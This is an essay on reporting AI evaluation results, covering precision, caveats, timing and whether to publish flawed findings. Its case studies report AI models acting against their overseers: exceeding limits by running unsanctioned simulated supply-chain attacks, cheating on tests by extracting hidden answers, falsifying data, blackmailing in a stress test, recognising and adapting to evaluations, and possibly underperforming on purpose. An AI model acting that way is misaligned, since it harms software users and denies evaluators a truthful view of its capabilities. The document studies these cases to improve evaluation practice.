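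Short access can prevent evaluators from drawing any conclusion. Apollo had access to Astra for three days, but it could run large numbers of tests while seeing the model's reasoning on only two of them. At the highest reasoning setting, Astra voiced awareness of being tested in 50.6% of samples. Apollo found little misbehaviour in most of its runs, but it concluded that, given this awareness and the short access, the finding was not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment. To its credit, OpenAI included this conclusion in its system card.

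Restrictions on publication can also leave a report incomplete. OpenAI reviews and approves outside assessments before publication to protect confidential information and check facts, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025).

A test that is too easy hides differences between strong models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra had an average success rate of 100% on a set of simulated network attacks, and GPT-5.6 Sol had 94%. No model could have beaten GPT-5.6 Sol by more than those 6 points, so evaluators can report that Astra solved every task, but they would need harder tasks to show how much better it is.

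### METR's "at least 16 hours"

When METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026, it estimated a 50% time horizon of "at least 16 hours", with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. Only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or longer, so a few successes or failures can greatly change an estimate in this range.

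"At least 16 hours" is easy to misread. It sounds like a minimum, but the interval extends down to 8.5 hours. METR doesn't give precise estimates above 16 hours because it has so few tasks of that length. A clearer version would be:

> We estimate that Claude Mythos Preview's 50% time horizon is above 16 hours, beyond the range our current tasks can measure reliably. The 95% confidence interval runs from 8.5 to 55 hours.

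METR believed its tasks could still distinguish a much more capable model from the best publicly known ones, but could not support precise comparisons or extrapolations at this level. A report could therefore reasonably say that Mythos had the longest horizon METR had measured, but not that it was twice as capable as the previous model.

METR's earlier wording for Claude Opus 4.5 was even more helpful, because readers could see which end of the interval to distrust. METR estimated a 50% time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. It added that it didn't think the high upper limit reflected the model's real capabilities, since it had too few long tasks to set that limit confidently. *LessWrong* readers discussed this wording under *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins*.

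The phrase "time horizon" needs explaining wherever it appears in a headline finding, because many readers will think it means how long a model can work alone. METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that the time horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long a human expert needs to complete it. The experts METR timed were new to each project, so a 16-hour time horizon is closer to two days' work for a new hire than for an experienced employee. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so the figure doesn't apply to office work in general.

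### GPT-6 Astra's simulated attacks

UK AISI tested Astra before its release by giving it a difficult cybersecurity exercise in a simulation. The model appeared to have internet access by accident and was seemingly able to leave the exercise and attack other people's software, but none of the targets was real. OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which would normally block such activity, were off.

Astra completed a supply-chain attack (an attack on software that other people rely on) in 29.2% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none. These figures come from Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

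UK AISI limited its claim to simulations in the title, "GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations", and again in the one-line summary. It named the model's awareness of the simulation as the main limit. The result could overstate the risk, because Astra may attack only when it correctly concludes that a target is fake. But in earlier real incidents, other companies' models had wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before they acted, so Astra might make the same mistake. UK AISI couldn't say how much this awareness affected the result and was running more experiments. It concluded only that Astra could possibly attempt such attacks outside a simulation, which is the strongest claim the evidence supports.

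The test ran without the classifiers, and OpenAI designed its standard safeguards to block this behaviour, so 29.2% is not an estimate of the rate for the released product. It is still evidence of how the model behaves without those classifiers.

The attack rate also depended on the instructions. In OpenAI's system card, Astra attacked in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention whether internet access was allowed, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out internet access more explicitly. The 12% is less than half the rate UK AISI published later in September, so anyone who quotes either figure should name the document it comes from.

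Help Net Security explained the simulation and the classifiers in its article but mentioned neither in its headline. The phrase "despite being told not to" best fits the runs with explicit instructions, in which attacks were rare. Punto Informatico's headline, *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* ("GPT-6 Astra can carry out supply-chain attacks"), presents something the model did in a simulation as a general ability, although the article also mentions the simulation.

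### Wording the finding

Each finding should make one claim about one evaluation. OpenAI wrote in its system card that Astra "is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol". In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 36 of 100, which fits the claim. In UK AISI's supply-chain test, however, Astra behaved worse than GPT-5.6 Sol. If each test had its own sentence, readers would see that Astra behaved better in some situations and worse in another. The security company Socket complained in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that OpenAI's launch announcement left out the unfavourable findings, although the system card describes them.

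Evaluators should use the past tense for what happened in the test, as in "the model solved 60 of 100 tasks." The present tense, as in "the model solves 60% of tasks," makes a prediction about other tasks, and is fine if the evaluators have argued for that prediction.

"We did not find" also means something different from "the model cannot". Irregular wrote of Astra that "the capabilities we observed did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". In December 2026, UK AISI announced that the same model had broken into a hardened simulated network in every completed run. Irregular's sentence can still be true because the two tests used different targets. If Irregular had written that Astra cannot attack hardened targets, that claim would now look wrong.

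OpenAI reports in its overview that it found no evidence that Astra hides its reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, but later in the same document it writes that the tests indicate Astra is "not able to". *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* criticises this and other claims about what Astra can't do as unjustified. The overview's wording is safer, provided that OpenAI also tells readers how hard it looked. Six days after publication, OpenAI added a warning to its alignment section that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

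The most important limit belongs in the same sentence as the number, because a journalist or an official may copy only that sentence. It is usually the limit that would most change what a reader does. For Astra's supply-chain attacks, the most important limit is that they took place in a simulation. The limits concerning the instructions and classifiers can follow in the next sentence.

### Rewriting an overstated finding

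UK AISI's December test, called Zero Energy, simulates a company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Suppose someone summarises the result as:

> GPT-6.2 Astra can hack a secure company in five hours.

The word "can" turns the result into a general ability, so the writer should replace it with what happened and how often:

> GPT-6.2 Astra hacked a secure company in all 12 attempts, in as little as five hours.

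Five hours was the fastest run. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* has the same figure in its headline, though the article adds that the median was about 15 hours. The median is a better guide to a typical run:

> GPT-6.2 Astra hacked a secure company in all 12 attempts, in a median time of about 15 hours.

There was no real company. The network had automated protection but no security staff to notice an attack and respond:

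> In all 12 attempts, GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the research systems in a simulated company network that was hardened but that nobody was defending. The median time was about 15 hours.

The writer still has to add the starting conditions. The model's safeguards were off, and a setup error had given it more access to internal systems than UK AISI intended, as Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The finished version is:

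> With its safeguards off and some unintended access to internal systems, GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the research systems in a simulated, hardened company network in all 12 attempts. The median time was about 15 hours. Nobody was defending the network, and the test does not show whether the model could have broken in from outside.

This is longer and duller than the original, but a company's security manager could act on it.

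The report should list the remaining limits and state whether each could have raised or lowered the result. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), UK AISI had turned off one Windows protection for technical reasons, and the systems lacked recent security updates. Both probably made the attack easier. A better harness, a bigger budget or human help could have made the model more successful. These limits don't cancel out, because the first two weaken the claim that the model can defeat a fully protected network, while the others mean that UK AISI may have underestimated what the model can do. UK AISI can still claim that the model found its own way through a hardened simulated network.

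### Do readers remember the caveats?

Four news articles about Zero Energy show roughly which limits reach the public. Help Net Security, Engadget and Infosecurity Magazine, in *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, all mentioned the disabled safeguards. Only Help Net Security and Mathur mentioned the setup error, which matters more to a company wondering whether the model could get in from outside. Infosecurity Magazine introduced the limits with "the usual caveats apply", which makes specific faults sound like a formality. Mathur called the network "weakly defended", a description that seems to come from an earlier and easier UK AISI test.

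Small changes of wording also matter. UK AISI found that every model it tested for cheating had attempted it. The Decoder kept the distinction between attempting and succeeding in *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, but The Next Web lost it in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. UK AISI was partly responsible, because it wrote "cheating behaviour" in its own summary line without saying whether the cheating succeeded.

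Readers may misread a result even when its caveat is prominent. Anthropic researchers reported that models had resorted to blackmail in a stress test, a situation designed to provoke bad behaviour. Evan Hubinger, who worked on the study, wrote that its artificial setting was "extremely front-and-centre" in all their discussion of it. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reports his argument that researchers aren't necessarily to blame when others misread a result. He was defending his own work, but UK AISI's experience with its Astra headline supports his argument.

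These examples are anecdotes, and they show what journalists wrote rather than what readers remembered. For better evidence, researchers could run an experiment that gives people the same finding with the main limit in the headline, beside the number or in a separate section, and asks them a week later what the test had shown. In the meantime, putting the limit beside the number adds only a few words, and anyone who copies the whole sentence will copy the limit too.

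## Weigh relevance, accuracy and timeliness

Evaluators could reduce many of these limits by taking longer. METR could write more long tasks, for example, and UK AISI could write new mathematics problems to check for contamination. But while they work, other people are deciding whether to buy, release or restrict the model. A rough result this week may help them more than a good one next month, or it may mislead them.

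### Does relevance come first?

Relevance should come first because people read an evaluation report to decide something or find something out, and a result with no bearing on that can't help them, however accurate or timely it is. The insurer could have learned its tool's score on the insurance law exam to within a tenth of a point, the day after asking, and still not have known whether to let the tool write letters.

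In *Policy-Oriented AI Evaluations*, a speaker from the research organisation RAND similarly argues that policymakers have to care about a result and be able to act on it. Evaluators may therefore do better to test an ability connected to an existing treaty or export control than the one that looks most worrying in isolation. The speaker also allows for results that point to new policies. Otherwise, evaluators might not test for dangers that no law yet covers.

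However, a relevant but inaccurate result can do far more damage than an irrelevant one. An insurer that receives an exam score will probably notice that it still knows nothing about the model's letters and look for better evidence. But if a grader that passes bad drafts gives the model 91% on real letters, the insurer will sign the contract.

Relevance also comes in degrees, and more relevant evaluations are often less accurate. The Active Site trial of beginners in a laboratory was much more relevant to worries about novices than a virology quiz is, but so few of them completed the core tasks that its main result was very uncertain. A quiz with hundreds of questions gives a much narrower interval for a less relevant quantity, and someone worried about novices can learn something from both.

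A late result can be as useless as an irrelevant one. In 2020 the French employment service began a trial in about 300 vocational schools to help pupils find work, with schools assigned at random. France extended the scheme nationally in 2025, while researchers were still waiting for career data on pupils who had left school in 2023, according to Alliancy's *L'IA promet d'accélérer l'évaluation des réformes, les données françaises freinent encore*. The study may still help improve the scheme, but it came too late to inform the decision to extend it.

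Evaluators should probably first identify the decision, then find out when someone will make it, and then get as much accuracy as the remaining time allows. If no result would be accurate enough to change the decision, they should drop the test or look for another one. Accountants rank timeliness lower, but companies publish accounts every year and investors can use this year's figures next year, whereas a developer releases a particular model only once.

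### Start with light tests

INESIA, the French institute in the International Network, has published advice for evaluators who are short of time, computing power, access or expertise. France set up INESIA in February 2025, and its members include the national cybersecurity agency and the computing research institute Inria, according to LeMagIT's *Évaluation des risques de l'IA* (2026). As UK AISI summarises INESIA's 2026 post, evaluators should start from the decision the evaluation is meant to inform, run lightweight tests to see quickly whether there is any signal worth investigating, and go deeper if there is. However small the test, they should state its limitations clearly in the report.

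Some evidence suggests that small tests can be good enough. HELM, a large collection of benchmarks for language models, is expensive to run in full. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* describes a 2024 finding by Perlitz and colleagues that evaluators could use 100 to 200 times less computing and still rank the models in nearly the same order. They could then spend the rest of the budget on the leading candidates. This is useful for choosing between models, but less so for judging whether one model has crossed a threshold, because a small test can get the order right and still be several points out on each score. A small test will also usually miss rare failures.

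Some steps are worth doing even when time is short. According to UK AISI, the network's members agreed that evaluators with few resources should still check the quality of their results, for example by analysing transcripts. METR's estimate of GPT-5.4's time horizon would have been about twice as long without such a review.

Evaluators can also save time by preparing before they have the model. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science describes preregistration as agreeing on the experiments, and on draft reports of the results, before starting work with the model. An evaluator who has already written the method section and set up empty results tables can publish sooner after the last run, and will find it harder to change the research question to fit the results. The network has not yet settled which tests to prioritise when resources are short.

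### How much testing can a regulator ask for?

Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) approach the problem from the regulator's side in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, published in *Science*. Under EU law, a public authority's demands must be proportionate to their aim. The paper grew out of workshops that the European Commission's AI Office held on how this principle applies to testing AI models for risk. Mougan and several co-authors work at the AI Office, but the paper does not represent the office's views (Knowledge4Policy, *New paper in Science*, 2026).

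The paper turns the legal principle into three conditions that an evaluation should meet before a regulator requires it:

- It is suitable if it provides enough information about the risk. Its conditions should be realistic, it should detect meaningful changes in ability, its tasks should relate to the specific risk, and the measurement should be rigorous.
- It is necessary if no other evaluation provides at least as much information with less burden. Burden includes money, computing, staff time and interference with the developer's business.
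- It is balanced if the burden isn't clearly out of proportion to the information, given how risky the model seems and how much the developer can afford.

Their case study concerns an attacker who uses a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. HonestCyberEval, the cheapest of the three methods they compare, shows the model the pieces of code that contain a planted flaw. A real attacker gets no such hint, so success is only a weak sign of danger, but a model that fails with the hint is unlikely to succeed without it. BountyBench resembles the work of security experts more closely and takes more effort to set up. CyberGym covers the most vulnerabilities and appears to cost the most. A regulator might require only HonestCyberEval at first, then require one of the others if there were signs of higher risk.

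A model's failure on the light test is reassuring only if the model performed as well as it could and the testers gave it a fair chance to succeed. A model that deliberately underperforms would fail the light test and never be given the more intensive one. Regulators could guard against this by occasionally requiring the more intensive test even after a model fails the light one.

Mougan and colleagues accept that nobody yet has a good way to measure how informative an evaluation is or to weigh that against its burden. They ask researchers who develop evaluations to document both. They treat time mainly as part of the burden of running the test, but an evaluator choosing between a result in February and a better one in April also needs to know what the reader would lose by waiting two months.

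### What is an early result worth?

Suppose a developer has just released a model that has a 20% chance of being dangerous. A dangerous model without extra safeguards does 100 units of harm a week. Extra safeguards on a safe model do 10 units of harm a week, because they get in the way of honest users. A dangerous model with extra safeguards does no harm, and neither does a safe model without them.

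Without a test, the developer can compare two expected costs:

No safeguards: 0.2 × 100 = 20 a week

Safeguards: 0.8 × 10 = 8 a week

So the developer should use the safeguards. Now suppose a quick test flags 80% of dangerous models (a sensitivity of 0.8) and clears 70% of safe ones (a specificity of 0.7). If the developer keeps the safeguards only when the test flags the model, the expected cost is:

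Missed dangers: 0.2 × 0.2 × 100 = 4

False alarms: 0.8 × 0.3 × 10 = 2.4

Total: 6.4 a week

The quick test saves 1.6 a week. If the full test needs another six weeks, reporting the quick result now saves 6 × 1.6 = 9.6.

If the quick test has a sensitivity of 0.6, a model that it clears still has a 12.5% chance of being dangerous. Removing the safeguards would then cost an average of 12.5 a week, compared with 8.75 for keeping them. The developer should keep them whatever the result, so the early report doesn't help with this decision. A developer who removed the safeguards whenever the test cleared a model would raise the overall expected cost from 8 to 10.4 a week.

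In this example, safeguards are worthwhile whenever the chance of danger is above 1 in 11. If the specificity stays at 0.7, the sensitivity must be above 0.72 for a clear result to bring the chance below that level. Evaluators can do this calculation before they run the test, using a range of guesses for the costs. If no plausible result would change what the reader does, reporting the result is not urgent.

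A test can be wrong about most safe models and still be useful. If it catches 98% of dangerous models but clears only 30% of safe ones, the expected loss is 6.0 a week, lower than with the first quick test. Many false alarms are acceptable because missing a dangerous model is ten times as bad as a false alarm. For the same reason, an easy test like HonestCyberEval can be a good place to start.

Preparing an early report takes time that staff could spend on the full test. If the full test is always right, each week of delay to it reduces the saving of 9.6 by 6.4, so a delay of more than a week and a half would cancel the saving.

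The example leaves out a lot. Nobody knows the real chance that a new model is dangerous, and the test's sensitivity is hard to estimate because evaluators would need a set of models known to be dangerous. Real safeguards sometimes fail. The developer pays for the safeguards while the public suffers most of the harm, so a developer that counts only its own costs may prefer to take the risk. The developer could also delay the release or limit it to a few customers.

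The example's most important omission may be that some decisions can't be reversed. In the example, a mistake does a certain amount of damage each week until someone corrects it. But a developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, can't take them back six weeks later. An early all-clear would need to be much more reliable before such a release.

### Alerts, preliminary reports and full reports

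An alert is a few sentences about a single finding that can't wait. Suppose that, during its test, the insurer sees the tool quote other people's addresses. It could write to the supplier and the supplier's other customers:

> 9 February. In 2 of the first 100 drafts we read, version 3 included another customer's address. Two of us have checked the drafts. We do not know the cause or how often this happens elsewhere. We suggest switching off document search for now. We will write again by 13 February.

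This has no confidence interval and doesn't need one, because two leaked addresses are enough reason to investigate. If the alarm turns out to be false, a firm loses little by switching off a search function for four days. The two people did need to check that the addresses were real and belonged to someone else.

A preliminary report presents part of the planned work:

> As of 10 February, we have marked 100 randomly chosen letters out of our 500. The tool got 76 right (95% confidence interval 66.8% to 83.3%). We have not yet compared it with our own staff. The score may move by several points, but it is unlikely to reach our minimum of 85%. The full report will follow on 20 February.

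The insurer can now approach another supplier ten days sooner. But the evaluators need to have decided beforehand to look at the first 100 letters. If they checked the score every few letters and stopped as soon as the interval fell below 85%, they would reject acceptable tools too often, since each check is another chance of an unlucky run.

The US and UK institutes wrote in their 2024 report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet that "the findings should be considered preliminary", in a passage quoted by CeSIA, a French AI safety centre. When findings are preliminary, readers also need to know what work remains, which conclusions that work could change and when to expect the next report.

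A full report covers all the planned tests, with the setup, uncertainty and limits. Which form is best depends on what the reader is doing:

| Purpose | What matters most | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent warning | Speed, once someone has confirmed that the failure is real | Alert, followed by a full report |
| Release decision | Enough accuracy to change the decision before the release date | Preliminary report to add safeguards, full report to remove them |
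| Procurement | Relevance to the buyer's own work, before the contract | Preliminary report to drop weak candidates, full report on the finalists |
| Trend tracking | The same method every time | Full reports at regular intervals |
| Science | Accuracy, and enough detail for others to repeat the work | Full report with data |

For release decisions, the table is based on the assumption that a missed danger does more harm than unnecessary safeguards, as in the worked example. OpenAI acted on this assumption when it warned of a possible danger with GPT-6 Astra before confirming one. But safeguards can sometimes do more harm, for example if a filter stops doctors from getting urgent answers. Even a full report before release has limits. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) argues that users' prompts and further training can change a model's behaviour so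 unpredictably that tests before release may miss where harm arises.

Buyers often need less certainty than regulators do. IDinsight's *How AI evaluation works in practice* found that teams building AI tools wanted enough clarity, at the right time, to decide whether to continue, adapt or pause. One team took its tool straight to users because their early reactions were more informative than further work on the model's performance. *i.AI's approach to evaluation* explains that the UK government's AI team changes its methods as a product moves from first idea to wide use. Mistakes become more serious along the way. BetterEvaluation's *Determine and secure resources*, which is about public programmes in general, recommends a larger budget when the evaluation will inform a decision about large-scale expansion, and a smaller one when the programme has already been thoroughly tested in a similar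 setting.

People who track trends need results they can compare. If evaluators replace an old test with a more relevant one, a jump in scores may come from the change of test rather than from better models. Evaluators should therefore run both tests on at least a few of the same models. Timeliness matters less to these readers, since a month's delay has little effect on a chart that covers five years.

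Scientists have the least reason to hurry, and often don't know who will use their work. Hong and colleagues tested models from mid-2025 and published in 2026, when newer ones were available. Their result was already old for anyone deciding about the latest model, but other researchers can still use the study's design and compare later trials with its result.

### Early and revised estimates in official statistics

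Statistics offices have long published rough figures early and better ones later. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis first estimates economic growth about a month after each quarter ends, then revises the figure as more data arrive. In January 2009 it estimated that the economy had shrunk at an annual rate of 3.8% in the last quarter of 2008. It revised the figure to 6.2% a month later and to 8.9% in 2011. The first estimate greatly understated the fall but correctly showed that the economy was shrinking fast. Congress passed a large stimulus law before the second estimate came out. Waiting would probably have been a mistake, though a more accurate first estimate might have led to a bigger law.

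A much smaller error caused more confusion in Britain. In April 2012 the Office for National Statistics estimated that the economy had shrunk by 0.2% in the first quarter. It was the second quarterly fall in a row, so newspapers announced a "double-dip" recession. In 2013 the office revised the figure to zero, which meant there had been no double-dip recession. An early estimate is most likely to mislead when it is close to a threshold that people care about. The insurer's preliminary 76% was well below its minimum, but a preliminary 84% would have been close enough to be a reason to wait.

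Statisticians also know from decades of revisions how much a first estimate usually changes. For US growth, the typical change between the first estimate and the latest one is more than a percentage point. AI evaluators have no comparable record. They could start one by printing the preliminary and final scores side by side in every full report and explaining any change. After a few years, readers would know how much to trust each evaluator's preliminary scores. The record would also include errors that a confidence interval leaves out, such as cheating that reviewers found later.

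### What the law fixes

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them by standard methods that reflect the state of the art. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that the act offers little guidance on what this means in practice. Much of the detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign as a way to show that they comply.

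A developer that has signed the code's safety chapter must give the AI Office a model report by the time it puts the model on the EU market. The report must describe the model, explain why the developer considers the risks acceptable, and include its evaluation results and any available reports from outside evaluators. If the AI Office believes the developer is acting in good faith, the report may be up to 15 business days late, but the developer must promptly send an interim report that includes its reasons for going ahead with the release. So the code already has a version of the preliminary report. The public may see less, because developers have to publish only a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

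The code also requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes. Mougan and colleagues point out that the code makes heavier testing depend on the results of lighter tests.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives the public more information. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations must publish a transparency report on their websites before or when they deploy a new or substantially modified model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far third-party evaluators were involved. Developers can meet these requirements by publishing a system card that contains all this information. The larger developers must also send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their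 models internally, normally every three months, so officials may learn of a danger before a model's release.

SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a developer's models or about how the developer manages that risk. It makes an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The rule covers launch announcements as well as the transparency report. A developer that clearly labels a result as preliminary and lists the remaining doubts should be well placed to use the exception. One that writes "our tests show the model is safe" after an afternoon of testing would probably have a harder time. The rule doesn't apply to an exaggerated mathematics score unless the score supports a claim about catastrophic risk. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, and the maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is small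 for companies of this size.

New York amended its RAISE Act in 2026 to follow California's law closely, including its requirement for a report at release, effective 1 January 2027. The two states differ more on deadlines for reporting critical safety incidents. New York gives large developers 72 hours, while California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

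Neither state law sets a minimum number of test items or requires a confidence interval, so a developer can legally meet the deadline by cutting its tests short if the report describes them honestly. The deadline also allows a developer to publish the report on release day, which is in time for customers but too late for anyone outside the company who wanted to argue against the release.

### Late model reports

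These deadlines respond to a real problem. In 2025 several developers released models before the reports that should have come with them:

| Model | Release | Model report |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's deep research | 2 February 2025 | 25 February |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | Mid-April |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None at release |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August |

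The developers gave reasons for some of these gaps. Google described its first release of Gemini 2.5 Pro as experimental and planned to publish the report when the model became generally available. OpenAI argued that GPT-4.1 didn't need a system card because it wasn't a frontier model. But people could already use both models. Grok 4 was available for six weeks before its report came out, as long as the wait for the full test in the worked example.

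Google's argument would probably fail today under SB 53. Under that law, a model is deployed once a third party can use it, unless the main purpose of that access is to develop or evaluate the model. The law has no separate exception for models labelled "experimental".

OpenAI did better with GPT-6 Astra in 2026. It warned of the possible danger in August, before the release, and published its safety overview and system card in September, the month the release began. This shows that a developer can report promptly on a model with dangerous abilities, though one case doesn't show that every developer now does.

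Independent results on Astra took longer. UK AISI tested the model before its release but published its rate of simulated supply-chain attacks only in late September, when customers were already using the model. The Zero Energy result followed in December. A company choosing a model in mid-September could read about the attacks in OpenAI's system card, but it couldn't see UK AISI's much higher rate. UK AISI may have needed the time to check such a serious finding, but a short preliminary report on release day, with the rate so far and its main limitation, would still have helped that company.

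## Decide whether to publish a flawed or incomplete result

Evaluators sometimes discover late in the work that a grader broke, the model cheated or many participants dropped out. They then have to decide whether readers would be better off with or without the result.

### What is wrong with the result?

An imprecise result has no known fault, but it could be far from the true value by chance. For example, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. Even with this wide range, METR could conclude that the model was a low-risk improvement on earlier ones.

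An incomplete result, like the one from the insurer's first 100 letters, covers only part of the planned work. A biased result, like the 91% from the insurer's AI grader, is too high or too low because of a fault in the test. A sound result can also do harm if people misunderstand it. UK AISI worded its finding about GPT-6 Astra's simulated attacks carefully, but anyone who misses the word "simulated" will believe something false.

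Waiting to publish a flawed or incomplete result helps only if more data are coming, and more data don't remove a bias or prevent readers from misreading the result.

| Problem | Usual answer | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Imprecise | Publish with a range | Delay if more data will arrive before the decision. Leave out the headline number if the range is too wide to be useful. |
| Incomplete | Publish the finished part and list what is missing | Delay if the rest will be ready in time. Send it only to those who must decide if the missing part could reverse the conclusion. |
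| Biased | Publish with the direction and size of the bias | Leave out the headline number if nobody knows the size. Publish only the method and the failure if nobody knows the direction either. |
| Sound but easy to misread | Publish with the main limit in the headline | Delay for a few days to try the wording on outsiders. Brief those who must decide before everyone else reads it. |

Readers can still learn something important when an evaluator publishes only the method and the failure. Apollo Research could not get meaningful results on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 because the model was too aware of being tested. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated* objects that this appeared as a procedural footnote. The objection seems fair, since anyone relying on outside tests would want to know that a leading tester could not test the model.

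Evaluators can also send a doubtful result only to the people who need it to make a decision, as they do with sensitive details and trusted readers. An official who can ask the evaluators about the result is less likely to misuse it than someone who reads it in a headline. However, fewer people can then spot mistakes, and the result may leak without its explanation.

Withholding the whole result is rarely right. It makes sense if, say, the evaluators tested the wrong model, and even then they should disclose that the test took place. (Evaluators may also hold back hazardous details, but they can do that with a perfectly good result.)

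### GPT-5.6 Sol's three time horizons

In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its usual software tasks. METR detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested on the same harness. In one task the model put code into its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated these attempts:

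| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

Each treatment has a different weakness. If METR counts cheating as failure, the estimate will be too low wherever the model could have solved the task honestly, while counting it as success credits the model for work it didn't do. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work.

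METR published all three estimates, though it considered none of them robust. If it had published only the 11.3-hour estimate from its standard method, readers could not have known how much the result depended on the scoring rule. That estimate's interval looked reasonable, but it ended at 40 hours, far below the other two estimates.

The relevance of the three figures also depends on what the reader wants to know. A company that wants finished, honest work has good reason to count cheating as failure, so the most relevant figure for that company is 11.3 hours, though it is still doubtful. Someone who worries about what the model could do if it tried needs to know whether it could have solved the tasks it cheated on without cheating, and none of the figures shows that.

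METR still assessed the risk and concluded that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones and would not allow fully automated AI research. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. This is weaker evidence than a measured time horizon, because the scores came from the developer and any one model could depart from the trend. METR was right to name this evidence, since readers might otherwise have assumed that the conclusion came from the three estimates.

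The cheating was itself a finding. METR found it partly reassuring because the model misbehaved openly and OpenAI reported incidents of its own, which suggests that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR added that it might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. It also warned that how often a model cheats can depend on the prompts and the wording of the tasks.

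OpenAI had to approve this report, as it does other outside assessments. According to METR, the review did not change the report's conclusions or tone, but OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on non-public information. METR therefore advises the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### METR's productivity follow-up

In 2025 METR reported that AI tools had slowed down experienced open-source developers. It began a second experiment with newer tools that August. Fifty-seven developers, ten of them from the original study, worked on more than 800 tasks. They listed each task in advance, and a random draw determined whether they could use AI for it.

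In February 2026 METR (2026) published the results, along with a warning that they were unreliable:

| Group | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original study, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Developers who returned | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

A minus sign means that tasks took less time with AI. METR calls this "a speedup of -18%", which a reader could mistake for a slowdown. Both of the newer intervals include zero, but METR worried more about the developers and tasks missing from the experiment. A growing number of developers didn't want to do half their work without AI, so the experiment lost people who expected the most from AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made both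 problems worse.

Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks. AI cuts the time by 10% on six of them and by 50% on the other four, so the true saving is 26%. If she submits only the six, the measured saving will be 10%, even if the experiment recruits a thousand developers like her.

METR therefore thought its estimates were probably lower bounds on the true speedup. It believed AI was likely helping developers more in early 2026 than a year before, but called its data "only very weak evidence" of how much more. It also listed other problems it considered smaller. Some developers ran several AI agents at once and couldn't say how long each task had taken. Others left tasks unfinished when they weren't allowed to use AI, and one finished none of those tasks.

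METR handled this well. It gave the raw figures, the likely direction of the bias and the reasons for it, and it released the data. The follow-up's title announced a change to the experiment's design and contained no percentage. Even so, *METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) describes posts that cited the follow-up as evidence of an 18% productivity boost. That figure came from the ten returning developers, and the posts also misdescribed it, since doing each task in 18% less time means doing 22% more tasks per hour.

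METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, experiments with fixed tasks, and experiments that assign each developer to work with or without AI throughout. In May METR (2026) published a survey about AI's effect on speed and on the value of people's work, and described surveys as a "flawed but useful" complement to other evidence. People find such questions hard to answer accurately. As Bowley points out, developers in the original study believed AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down. If people still overestimate the benefit, the survey figures will be too high and the experiment's too low, so together they would give a range for the true effect that neither could give alone.

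### The case for publishing and the case against

The best argument for publishing is that withholding a result also misleads people. If METR had withheld its new data, people would have kept citing the 19% slowdown as if it described current tools. A participant in the original study had already warned, in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, that anyone citing the result three months later would be making a mistake.

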